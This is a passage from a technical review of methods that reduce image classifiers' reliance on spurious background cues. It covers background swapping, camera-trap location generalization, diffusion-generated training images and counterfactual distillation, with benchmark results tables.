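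Waterbirds may also give pasting an advantage, because its test images are cut-out birds on separate scenes, much like the composites. Chang and colleagues left one form of background swapping out of their ImageNet-9 comparison because it built training images the same way as the test images.

### Why did heavier augmentation do harm?

When the minority groups were missing, adding mixup, CutMix and colour jitter lowered worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. Roder and Schweighofer had expected an improvement. They rule out underfitting because accuracy on the validation images was about the same with and without the extra augmentation. They suggest that the extra augmentation strengthens the classifier's bias towards the background, but they did not test this.

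CutMix could plausibly strengthen the spurious correlation, because its patches sometimes contain only background. When every waterbird is on water, these patches teach the network to predict "waterbird" from water alone. The wider gap that Mo and colleagues measured is consistent with this explanation. But Roder and Schweighofer added all three augmentations together, so their results can't show which one caused the harm.

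The harm also depends on the network. With the vision transformer, the same augmentations changed worst-group accuracy from 63.1% to 66.0% when all groups were present and from 21.4% to 19.4% when the minority groups were absent. Both changes are within the variation between runs.

Other evidence on generic augmentation is also mixed. *Corner Cases* (2025) compares a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without augmentation with one trained using mixup, CutMix, random erasing and AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of image changes. The augmented network did better on three groups of test images but worse on the fourth, at every object size. *Corner Cases* suggests that such augmentation may highlight spurious features, but this is again an untested interpretation.

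*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) describes a case in which generic augmentation helped. Photographs of cats and dogs carried an artificial mark whose position depended on the class. Randomly shifting the mark or cropping the images could improve test accuracy, even when the positions for the two classes never overlapped. The mark's position still indicated the class, but it had become harder to learn. Cropping is less likely to make a lake or forest background harder to learn, because the background fills most of the picture wherever it is cropped.

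### Dogs and vehicles on generated backgrounds

Waterbirds has only two classes and two kinds of background. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) made a harder test, *Spawrious*, with four dog breeds and six backgrounds. They generated about 152,000 images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and used a captioning model to discard those without a recognisable dog.

In the one-to-one settings, each breed has its own usual background. In the hard version, for example, 97% of bulldog images in one half of the training data show a jungle, as do 87% in the other half. The remaining bulldogs are on a beach, a background that all four breeds share. The test images show bulldogs only on mountains, where the training images show only dachshunds. In the many-to-many settings, two breeds appear in training only on one pair of backgrounds, the other two appear only on another pair, and the test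 swaps the pairs.

The table gives worst-group accuracy from Roder and Schweighofer. (The names of the many-to-many levels differ between the original paper and its code, and these follow the code.)

| Setting | Standard | Heavy augmentation | Group DRO | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 89.1 | 31.6 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 88.9 |
| One-to-one, medium | 34.5 | 11.3 | 54.9 | 70.4 | 72.5 |
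| One-to-one, hard | 71.7 | 25.9 | 80.1 | 74.9 | 81.4 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 81.1 | 50.9 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.6 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 50.7 | 28.5 | 47.3 | 77.8 | 78.0 |
| Many-to-many, hard | 51.3 | 19.6 | 47.1 | 66.7 | 64.3 |

AutoBackSwap came first in four of the six settings, though by only 0.2 points in one of them. In the hardest many-to-many setting, Chang and colleagues' method was 2.4 points ahead, but AutoBackSwap's results there had a standard deviation of 6.6 points. The two methods had the same average accuracy.

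AutoBackSwap lost more clearly in the easy one-to-one setting, where its worst-group accuracy was no better than standard training's and 4.4 points below that of Chang and colleagues' method. Standard training already reached 89.1% in the worst group, so there was little background reliance left to remove, and imperfect cut-outs may have cancelled the benefit. Average accuracy still rose from 93.3% to 95.8%.

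Heavy augmentation lowered worst-group accuracy in every setting, by 22 to 58 points. These losses are much larger than those on Waterbirds with all its groups, and they occurred with images that were not cut-and-paste composites.

Roder and Schweighofer also generated their own dataset, Spurious Vehicles, which shows sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road scenes. It follows the many-to-many design and has 256 images for each of the 16 combinations of vehicle and scene. A classifier that used only the scene would get every test image wrong, because it would associate each scene with the wrong pair of vehicles.

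| Training on Spurious Vehicles | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.5 | 37.9 |
| Heavy augmentation | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Last layer retrained | 9.2 | 54.9 |
| Chang and colleagues | 87.5 | 95.3 |
| AutoBackSwap | 87.2 | 95.3 |
| AutoBackSwap with detailed masks | 90.1 | 96.3 |

Random guessing would give 25% accuracy, so the average of 11.8% with heavy augmentation means that the scenes led the classifier to wrong answers. Both methods that edit the background avoided this, and they performed almost equally well.

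### What the cut-outs need

Roder and Schweighofer varied each step of AutoBackSwap on Waterbirds to test how precise each one has to be. Coarsening the grid from 16 × 16 patches to 8 × 8 or 4 × 4 substantially reduced worst-group accuracy, however many images they labelled. Finer grids improved it slightly, but only with enough labelled images.

Marking too little of the bird, by labelling only patches wholly inside it, caused a large drop, while marking too much, by labelling every patch that touched it, caused a slight one. If the detector misses a wing, the wing stays in the supposedly empty background. The composite then shows parts of two birds, possibly from different classes, with a label for only one. A thin rim of old background around the pasted bird seems to do less damage.

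The choice of infilling made little difference in AutoBackSwap. AOT-GAN beat simple fillings, such as scrambled pixels or the background's average colour, by only about two points in the worst group. But in Chang and colleagues' method, a crude filling could do harm. Replacing the object with repeated strips of background lowered accuracy on Mixed-Rand from 51.5% to 46.5%, while using a generative model raised it to 53.3%. Flaws in the filling may do more harm when the image has a counterfactual label, because a network can learn that a visible repair means "not a dog". In AutoBackSwap, repairs appear behind objects of every class, so they do not predict the label.

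The rule for drawing backgrounds made little difference either:

| How the method draws a background | Worst group, all groups | Worst group, no minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| Choose water or land equally often | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Choose either class equally often | 93.0 | 92.2 |
| Choose from all backgrounds | 93.1 | 91.7 |

Drawing from all backgrounds puts about 74% of the birds in each class on land. All three rules remove the correlation because they choose the background without regard to the bird.

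### General-purpose models without training

A model trained on a vast range of images might not need this augmentation. Roder and Schweighofer tested three such models zero-shot, without training them on the benchmark. They gave SAM 3 the class names and chose the class for which it marked the largest area. With CLIP, they chose the class name that best matched the image. They asked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to name the class and ignore the background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

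| Model | Waterbirds | Spawrious, lowest of six settings | Spawrious, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 38.0 | 51.2 | 64.0 |
| CLIP | 31.5 | 79.6 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.6 | 72.8 | 85.7 |

The contrast is sharpest for CLIP. On Waterbirds it did worse than a network trained in the standard way on all four groups, but in three of the six Spawrious settings it beat every trained method, by up to 18 points. Qwen3-VL also beat every trained method in those three settings. Its accuracy on Waterbirds dropped significantly without the instruction to ignore the background.

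Roder and Schweighofer attribute the contrast to the models' original training data. Dogs are very common in that data, and their breeds have no strong link with deserts or jungles, whereas waterbirds appear mostly near water. Retraining a model on a benchmark's own images biases it towards their backgrounds, but a general model can already have a background bias before retraining.

The class names may also matter. "Corgi" names a familiar kind of animal, but "waterbird" groups many species and contains the word "water", which could make CLIP favour images with lakes. Errors in Waterbirds could also lower an accurate model's score. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found landbirds labelled as waterbirds because their species had similar names, and background scenes that already contained other birds. Testing the models with species names on corrected images would help separate these explanations.

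### Swapping on the whole of ImageNet

Background swapping also works with a thousand classes. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, find the object in each ImageNet photograph with a segmentation model that takes the class name as a prompt. This yields up to three candidate masks per image. Six trained classifiers then help to choose the best one, by maximising

log P(class | object) + log(1 − P(class | background)) + 2 log(1 − |s − 0.1|)

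where the probabilities are averages over the six classifiers and s is the area of the object divided by that of the background. The first term favours a cut-out that shows the object clearly, and the second favours a background that doesn't reveal the class. The last term discourages very large cut-outs.

Random swapping had lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs in ImageNet-9, but Nauen and colleagues' method usually raised it. A mid-sized vision transformer trained with light augmentation improved from 69.5% to 75.5%. With RandAugment, mixup and CutMix, the same model stayed at 81.9%, while a larger one rose from 79.3% to 82.4%. They also report much lower reliance on backgrounds in tests with swapped scenes. Their method varies the object's size and position too, and can mix in original photographs, so the gains in ordinary accuracy may not come from the swapped backgrounds.

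### Where swapping cannot help

Swapping backgrounds breaks a correlation only if the spurious attribute is in the background. It cannot break the one in CelebA, where the attribute is whether a face looks male or female, because the face is pasted along with the rest of the person. Similarly, if most tractors were green and most harvesters red, swapping backgrounds would not change their colours. Chang and colleagues suggest recolouring objects in such cases, but this requires knowing which attribute is spurious.

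The method also requires an object that can be separated from its surroundings. Hair, smoke, reflections and partly hidden animals have no clean outline, and some classes, such as "beach" or "garage", are themselves settings. AutoBackSwap does not try to match an object's scale, lighting or position to its new scene, and Roder and Schweighofer warn that unrealistic composites could cause unexpected failures in safety-critical uses.

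All these benchmarks except Waterbirds have roughly equal classes, so they offer little evidence about classes with only a handful of images, for which swapping supplies new settings but no new objects. In Waterbirds, Spurious Vehicles and five of the six Spawrious settings, every kind of background in the test also appears in the training data with another class, so swapping can produce the combinations in the test. High scores on these tests therefore do not show how a classifier would handle a background that is new to all its classes. The remaining Spawrious setting, medium one-to-one, tests corgis on snow although no training image shows snow.

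## Camera-trap photographs: copying animals between locations

Camera traps test classifiers on backgrounds that really are new. Ecologists fix each camera in one spot in the wild, where heat or movement triggers it to take pictures. Each camera's photographs all have nearly the same background, and a classifier trained on some cameras has to work on others. The classes are also uneven. More than half of the 3.7 million North American images studied in *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset* (Liu and Burghardt, 2025) show domestic cows.

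### The same animals in a new place

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured how much accuracy depends on location. They used 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. They trained on ten cameras, tested on nine others and kept one for validation. To test accuracy at familiar locations, they trained on photographs from even days and tested on photographs from odd days, so both sets covered the same seasons.

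| Input to the classifier | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Animal cropped out | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error more than doubled in both cases. The cameras were all in one region and the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so a change in class frequencies probably does not explain the difference. Quadrupling the number of images per training location raised accuracy on cropped animals at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Using ten training locations instead of two made little difference either, although Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten.

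Cropping removes most of the background, but it did not reduce the relative increase in error. Some of the gap must therefore come from other differences between cameras, such as lighting, viewing angle and the use of infrared or flash, or from the strip of background left around the animal.

Detection generalized to new locations much better than classification did. The average precision of a detector, which draws boxes around animals, fell only from about 77% to 71%.

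### iWildCam and the average over species

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes a larger test, iWildCam, with 203,029 photographs taken by 323 cameras in several countries. It has 182 classes, and about a third of the images belong to the class "empty". The training set comes from 243 cameras, the validation set from 32 and the test set from 48. Another test set contains photographs that the training cameras took on different days.

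Ordinary accuracy depends mostly on the common classes, but rare and endangered species are often the most important ones to monitor. Koh and colleagues therefore use macro F1. For each class, F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the class's images that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the classes in the test set, so a species with five photographs counts as much as one with 5,000. A classifier that always predicted "empty" would have an accuracy of about 34%, but its macro F1 over 182 classes would be 0.3%.

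With standard training, macro F1 was 47.0% at familiar cameras and 31.0% at new ones. Accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%, which suggests that performance dropped most on the rarer classes. New backgrounds may not explain the whole 16-point fall in F1, because the two test sets contain somewhat different species.

Rebalancing lowered macro F1 at new cameras, to 26.2% when every class had equal weight and to 23.9% with group DRO, which treated each camera as a group. No experiment isolates the cause, but if only two cameras have photographed a species, giving its images more weight also gives those two backgrounds more weight.

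### Habitat is evidence, but a fallen log is not

The background is only a shortcut in Waterbirds, but in photographs of wild animals it also shows the habitat, which can help identify the animal because animals live only in certain habitats. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides image features by whether they vary between locations and whether they help identify the animal at new locations.

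| | Does not vary by location | Varies by location |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to identify the animal | Shape and markings | Habitat, such as savanna or rainforest |
| Does not help | Which way the animal faces | Details of the scene, such as two trees or three |

Whether a detail is useful or useless depends on whether it predicts the species across all possible locations. In a training set with few cameras, a useless detail can still predict the species. If the only camera that photographs ocelots faces a fallen log, the log predicts "ocelot". Rare classes acquire false cues from small samples in much the same way, but here the number of cameras matters more than the number of photographs, because another thousand pictures from the same camera would all show the log.

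Habitat still helps identify animals at a new camera, because ocelots may turn up in another Guatemalan forest but not in a Kenyan savanna. It helps most when the animal is hard to see. Gao and colleagues show examples in which the animal is so dark, distant, blurred or well camouflaged that even a person might struggle to find it.

### Where to paste the animal

Gao and colleagues tested two versions of background swapping. Both cut the animal out along an automatically drawn outline and paste it onto one of the 48,021 empty photographs in the training set. Random pasting uses empty photographs from any camera, while restricted pasting uses only those from cameras that have also photographed the same species.

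Suppose a blurred spotted cat could equally well be an ocelot, which lives in the Americas, or a serval, which lives in Africa. Random pasting puts both cats in Guatemalan forests and Kenyan savannas, so the classifier learns to ignore habitat and can only guess. Restricted pasting keeps ocelots in the Americas and servals in Africa, so the classifier can use habitat to tell them apart. It also moves each species between cameras, which makes background objects, such as a log in front of one camera, weaker cues to the species.

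The restricted version needs no map or habitat labels. To check that it preserves geography, Gao and colleagues tried pasting animals only within the same country, using coordinates available for about half the cameras. This gave a macro F1 of 36.7% at new cameras, compared with 36.5% for the species rule.

The species rule has two weaknesses. If only one camera has photographed a species, the animal can be pasted only onto other pictures from that camera, so the species that most need new backgrounds get the fewest. The rule also leaves some spurious correlations in place. If a camera has photographed deer but never foxes, no fox is pasted onto its pictures, so the classifier still treats a log in that camera's view as evidence against "fox".

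### Results at familiar and new cameras

The table gives macro F1 in per cent for a ResNet-50, averaged over five runs. LISA, the selective mixup method tested earlier on Waterbirds, here blends images of the same species from different cameras. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) treats each camera as a separate environment.

| Training | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 | 16.3 |
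| Mixup | 45.5 | 28.9 | 16.6 |
| CutMix | 45.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 | 15.6 |
| LISA | 45.4 | 29.6 | 15.8 |
| IRM | 39.4 | 27.8 | 11.6 |
| Random pasting | 47.1 | 34.7 | 12.4 |
| Restricted pasting | 50.2 | 36.5 | 13.7 |

RandAugment helped by similar amounts at familiar and new cameras, as one would expect if it produced a better classifier overall. Mixup and CutMix did slightly worse than no augmentation at both sets of cameras.

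Random pasting gained 4.5 points at new cameras but only 0.6 at familiar ones, which is good evidence that it made the classifier less dependent on particular cameras. Restricting the backgrounds added another 1.8 points at new cameras and 3.1 at familiar ones, so most of the improvement at new cameras came from random pasting. The 1.8-point gain is nearly three times its standard error, but *Improving Baselines in the Wild* reports that validation and test performance are only weakly correlated on iWildCam, which makes small differences between tuned methods less certain.

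IRM's performance fell the least between familiar and new cameras, but it was worse than standard training at both, so a smaller fall does not by itself make a method better.

A second experiment, with bird calls, gives stronger evidence for keeping the habitat the same when pasting. Gao and colleagues turned sound recordings into images and pasted the calls onto other recordings, whose background noise includes local insects. At new microphones, macro F1 was 27.8% without augmentation, 33.7% with backgrounds from any region and 37.8% with backgrounds from the same region. At familiar microphones, the two kinds of pasting did about equally well.

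On iWildCam, a stronger starting model helped more than any augmentation. Without augmentation, a large version of CLIP, further trained on the camera-trap photographs, reached 43.5% at new cameras. Restricted pasting raised this to 45.5%, a gain of 2 points, compared with 6.3 points for the ResNet-50.

### A linear model of new locations

Gao and colleagues also proved that augmentation of this kind helps in a simplified setting. Each location has some habitat properties, μ_hab, and some misleading ones, all drawn independently from normal distributions with variance τ². An image shows both with added noise of variance σ². The task is to predict a number instead of a species:

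y = β_obj · x_obj + β_hab · μ_hab + noise

Here x_obj describes the animal, and the βs are fixed weights. The misleading properties do not affect y. But when there are few training locations, these properties help identify the location and therefore its habitat, so a model fitted to the training data uses them.

The proofs assume a linear model, unlimited images from each of D training locations, and new locations drawn from the same distribution as the training ones. They also assume that each augmentation replaces exactly the features it is meant to replace. Let p be the total number of features that vary by location, and let γ² = τ²/σ². The results compare each model's expected squared error at new locations with that of the best possible linear model. The extra error is a multiple of

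K = τ²γ²‖β_hab‖² / (1 + γ²)

| Training | Extra error at new locations |
|---|---|
| No augmentation, or generic augmentation | At least K(1 − D/p), if D is less than p |
| Every location feature replaced | Exactly K, for any D |
| Only misleading features replaced | Shrinks roughly in proportion to log(D)/D once D is large enough |

For example, with 243 locations (as in the iWildCam training set), 5 habitat features, 500 misleading ones and γ² = 10, the extra error is at least 0.52K without augmentation and exactly K with complete invariance. It is at most about 0.035K when augmentation changes only the misleading features. This advantage depends on having few habitat features, because the model can then learn to use them from far fewer locations.

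The theory does not predict the success of random pasting, which discards habitat but still beat standard training by 4.5 points. Simulations with only 5,000 images in total suggest that limited data could explain this. In these simulations, complete invariance did better than no augmentation when there were few locations and worse when there were many. Generic augmentation also helped, because it made individual images harder to memorise. Many iWildCam species have few photographs, so the dataset may be closer to this case than to one with unlimited images. Random pasting was also not completely invariant, since training left some photographs unaltered.

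### Where camera-trap recognition stands in 2026

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes new locations as a persistent difficulty and recommends testing a model at unseen sites before using it.

Many current systems first use a general detector to find the animal, then classify the cropped image. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites a large comparison in which this approach raised macro F1 by around 25% over classifying whole photographs. Fergus adapted DeepFaune, an openly available classifier for European wildlife, to 28 British classes. The adapted model correctly classified 88.8% of 20,212 photographs from a British citizen-science project, and a version built on a newer base model reached 90.6%. Training on a tenth of the crops, about 150 per class, gave similar accuracy. These figures are far higher than those for iWildCam, but they measure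 accuracy instead of macro F1 and cover many fewer classes, from a single country.

Results across many sites are more uneven. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on biological images and text, on images from 546 camera traps. Without further training, the model's average accuracy across species exceeded 90% at 161 traps but was between 50% and 80% at another 162.

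Training on a site's own photographs often made the model worse. At 20 selected cameras, Jeon and colleagues repeatedly trained the model on all the images collected so far and tested it on the next period. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. They blame class imbalance and changes over time in both the animals and the background, such as vegetation and weather. On average, the two most common classes at a camera made up about 71% of its images.

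Combining balanced softmax with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, raised the average to 82.2%. In a separate test with training images from every period, each technique alone gained less than one point over ordinary training, but together they gained substantially more. Correcting for class counts may therefore work better when training can't easily overwrite what the network learned earlier.

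### Keeping the useful part of the context

Cropping a photograph to the animal removes some evidence about the habitat, but a system can supply that evidence separately. SpeciesNet, a classifier with more than 2,000 labels, combines its predictions with a geographic filter. Jeon and colleagues gave their model a list of the species expected at each camera, and also enlarged the crops by 50% to keep some background. A filter or list can rule out a serval in Guatemala without training the network to recognise the log in a particular camera's view.

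Backgrounds can contain useful information besides location, though. *The PanAf-SBR Dataset* (2026), a study of great-ape behaviour in camera-trap videos, blacked out everything except the apes. Mean average precision fell from 49.7% to 28.1%, even though the model was also trained on the blacked-out videos. Precision and recall at one fixed confidence threshold improved, so the harm depended on the measure. Recognising behaviour may also depend more on the surroundings than recognising species does.

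Relying on habitat can also cause mistakes when a species spreads. Restricted pasting shows an animal only at cameras that have already recorded its species, and a strict geographic filter would reject the first invasive squirrel in a new region. Such a mistake would barely change the average score over ordinary new cameras, although the first sighting may be the one that ecologists most need.

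## Training on generated images

Cut-and-paste methods can only reuse backgrounds from existing photographs. A text-to-image model can generate a forest around a waterbird even if no training photograph shows a waterbird in a forest. Unlike background swapping, it can also change the bird while keeping the forest, or change a person's hair colour.

The methods in this section use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then generate new images from noise. To change only part of a photograph, a method adds noise inside a mask, and the model fills that area in again. The three main designs differ in what they change and in what people must supply.

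| Design | What it changes | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Generated backgrounds | Everything except the object | Group labels for training and validation images, and descriptions of backgrounds |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | The object | Group labels for validation images, and 20 to 40 example images per class |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Whatever makes the classifier change its answer | A teacher who labels the altered images |

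### New backgrounds for the same object

Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, first use two general-purpose models to detect the object and trace its outline. A diffusion model, FLUX.1-Fill, then repaints everything outside the outline four times, each time from a different description. For Waterbirds, the descriptions are of an ocean, a lake, a rocky mountain landscape and a forest. The method pastes the original object back on top, in case the repainting altered it, and discards any image in which the detector no longer finds the object.

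These images could simply join the training set, but Yadav and colleagues argue that the network could then go on using the background. They therefore start with contrastive learning, which needs no class labels. Each batch contains two versions of every object, on different generated backgrounds. For image m, whose partner is p, the loss is

−log( exp(s(m, p)/τ) / Σ_{n≠m} exp(s(m, n)/τ) )

Here s is the cosine similarity between two images' features, and τ = 0.2. The loss is low when an image's features are closer to its partner's than to those of the other images in the batch. Because the partner has a different background, the features have to describe the object. Two of the six possible background pairs, ocean with lake and mountain with forest, are still broadly similar. The network then trains on the class labels, using group DRO after a two-epoch warm-up.

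The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In the MetaShift training set, cats appear with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes, while in the test set both animals appear with shelves. The NICO++ task is to tell foxes from wolves in autumn scenes and dim light, which are absent from the training set. DaC combines parts of existing training images and uses no generator.

| Training | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
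|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 59.8 | 81.9 |
| DaC | 92.4 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| Generated backgrounds | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

The generated backgrounds ranked first on all three datasets, but only the lead on MetaShift is large enough to matter. On NICO++, the lead over last-layer retraining is 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of nearly four points. The MetaShift test also has a single setting, so its "worst group" is the less accurate of the two classes.

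Without the contrastive stage, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 89.6%. Group DRO reached 91.6% without any generated images, so adding the images alone seems to have brought no benefit. No run applied the contrastive stage to ordinary crops of the original photographs. Some of the gain might therefore come from the extra stage of training rather than the new backgrounds.

### Turning common groups into rare ones

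Diffusion Driven Balancing instead keeps the forest and turns the landbird into a waterbird, which adds an image to one of the rare groups. *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) does this in four steps.

1. **Learn a word for each class.** A technique called textual inversion finds an artificial word that leads Stable Diffusion to reproduce the example images of a class.
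2. **Choose images to change.** The method takes the training images with the lowest loss in each class, on the assumption that these come from the common groups.
3. **Repaint the object.** A segmentation model finds the bird, and Stable Diffusion replaces it, using the new word for the other class.
4. **Prune and retrain.** The method discards failed images, then retrains the classifier on the rest together with the original data, giving the generated images extra weight.

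Pruning keeps an image only if the original classifier's probability for the old class falls below that class's average and the repainted region contributes enough to the score for the new class. On Waterbirds, the method kept 769 of the 1,300 landbirds it changed into waterbirds, and 719 of the 1,112 waterbirds it changed into landbirds. Nearly all of the 769 new waterbirds stand on land, where the training set had only 56. Landbirds had outnumbered waterbirds on land by 62 to 1, and the new images lower this ratio to about 4 to 1 even before the extra weight is applied.

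The next table again shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6 | 42.2 | 67.0 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| DaC | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing, no pruning | 91.3 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | 93.0 | 85.8 | 81.2 |

On CelebA, the method can turn a photo of a dark-haired man into one of a blond man. It doubled the worst-group accuracy of standard training, but two methods that don't use a generator did better. One reason is that the method uses low loss to identify images from the more common group, and neither group is clearly more common among non-blond faces. Of the 12,000 non-blond images it chose, 5,125 came from the group it treats as the minority.

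The Waterbirds score depends heavily on the number of example images used for textual inversion. Worst-group accuracy was 93.0% with 30 images, but between 89.9% and 90.5% with 10, 20 or 40. Yadav and colleagues list the same method at 88.4%. A fair estimate is therefore around 90%, which careful rebalancing also reaches.

### Changing an image until the classifier changes its answer

In both of these designs, a person decides which part of the image to change. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) instead uses the classifier to find that part. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) alter each training image just enough to change the classifier's prediction. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals.) A teacher then decides which class the altered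 image, called a counterfactual, belongs to. The classifier trains again with these images and the teacher's labels, and the cycle can repeat.

If the classifier labels a woman "blond", the method searches for a change to the image that flips the label to "not blond". If the change darkens her hair, the teacher's label also flips, and the classifier was using the right evidence. If the change makes the face look male but leaves the hair alone, the teacher's label stays "blond". This mismatch reveals the shortcut, and the changed image is a correctly labelled picture of a blond man, the rarest group in CelebA.

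The search for a small change can easily produce noise that fools the classifier but means nothing to a person. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that the method avoids this by using a diffusion model to keep the image realistic and a smoothed copy of the classifier to guide the search. When the method makes several counterfactuals from one photograph, it blocks the changes it has already used so that other cues appear.

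Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five datasets, four of them with 1,000 images and a very strong correlation.

- **Squares:** the brightness of a small square defines the class, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- **Smiling:** faces carry a copyright tag that is usually more opaque when the person smiles.
- **Blond:** CelebA hair colour, with male or female as the shortcut.
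- **Camelyon17:** tumour detection, with the hospital as the shortcut.
- **Follicles:** microscope images of rat ovaries. The number of cell layers defines the stage of a follicle, but size is a good clue to it.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups. RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to the direction in its features that represents the shortcut.

| Training | Squares | Smiling | Blond | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
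|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Unguided diffusion images | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| Last layer retrained | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| CFKD | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first on four datasets and second on Camelyon17. Bender and colleagues point out that the other correction methods had perfect group labels, which CFKD does not need. But CFKD also had an advantage, because its teacher in these tests was an "oracle", a classifier trained on data that lacked the planted correlation and that the other methods were not given. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but only in a test on Squares with a weaker correlation.

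Several controls help to separate the effect of the images from that of the teacher. The row for unguided images shows results for images generated by the same diffusion model without steering it towards the classifier's weaknesses. These images helped on Smiling and slightly on Squares, but didn't help on the other three datasets, so generating more data is rarely enough on its own.

Another control kept the oracle but changed the method for generating counterfactuals. On Camelyon17, three alternative methods gave between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than the original classifier, whereas the usual method gave 78.7%. The oracle therefore helps little unless the counterfactuals change the right feature. When a teacher accepted or rejected images at random, the classifier for Squares fell to chance. This shows that the labels matter, but random labels do harm, so the comparison overstates how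 much correct labels help.

CFKD worked on Squares and Smiling even when the rare groups were empty, which left rebalancing no examples to use. It also improved classifiers when the data had no planted correlation. Bender and colleagues take this as a sign that CFKD removed other, unknown shortcuts. The classifier might equally have learned more about smiles or squares from the oracle. A run in which the oracle labeled the unguided images would help settle this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

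### Distillation when one class is rare

When a class has few images, a classifier can learn false cues that appear in them by chance, and counterfactuals might expose these cues even if nobody knows what they are. Hackstein and Bender tested this with 100 or 200 images of the rare class and no planted shortcut. Oracle classifiers, trained on better data, stood in for human experts and labelled counterfactuals made from 1,000 images. The table shows F1 scores with ten common-class images for every rare-class image. Batch balancing draws the two classes equally often, and CFKD starts from the resulting classifier.

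| Task | Rare images | Batch balancing | Focal loss | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 100 | 77.6 | 83.3 | 89.6 |
| Smiling faces | 200 | 85.0 | 83.5 | 88.0 |
| Male faces | 100 | 80.1 | 85.7 | 88.1 |
| Male faces | 200 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 92.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 100 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 92.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 200 | 92.7 | 92.9 | 93.6 |

CFKD gained 4.2 to 12.0 points over batch balancing with 100 rare images, and 0.9 to 3.7 points with 200. The gain should shrink if CFKD corrects chance cues, because these become much less common as a class grows. But a classifier that has seen fewer rare images also has more to learn from an oracle. The two explanations can't be distinguished from F1 scores, and there were no groups in which to check for a shortcut. The scores are also noisy, since CFKD did worse on smiling faces with 200 rare images than with 100.

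### A check against reweighting

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with reweighting in a harder setting than Waterbirds or CelebA usually provides. Except for Follicles, each training set had 800 images, with eight in each rare group, and each validation set had two images per rare group. Each dataset had two versions, one with a rare group in both classes and one with a rare group in only one class. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Both reweighting methods used true group labels.

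| Dataset | Original | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Squares, one rare group | 12.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, one rare group | 1.0 | 1.5 | 42.7 | 84.4 |
| Blond, two rare groups | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Blond, one rare group | 40.6 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 67.9 |
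| Camelyon17, two rare groups | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, one rare group | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

CFKD beat both reweighting methods on all the square and face datasets, often by a wide margin. On the three sets of microscope images, at least one reweighting method did better. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets in a comparison that also included RR-ClArC and a related method.

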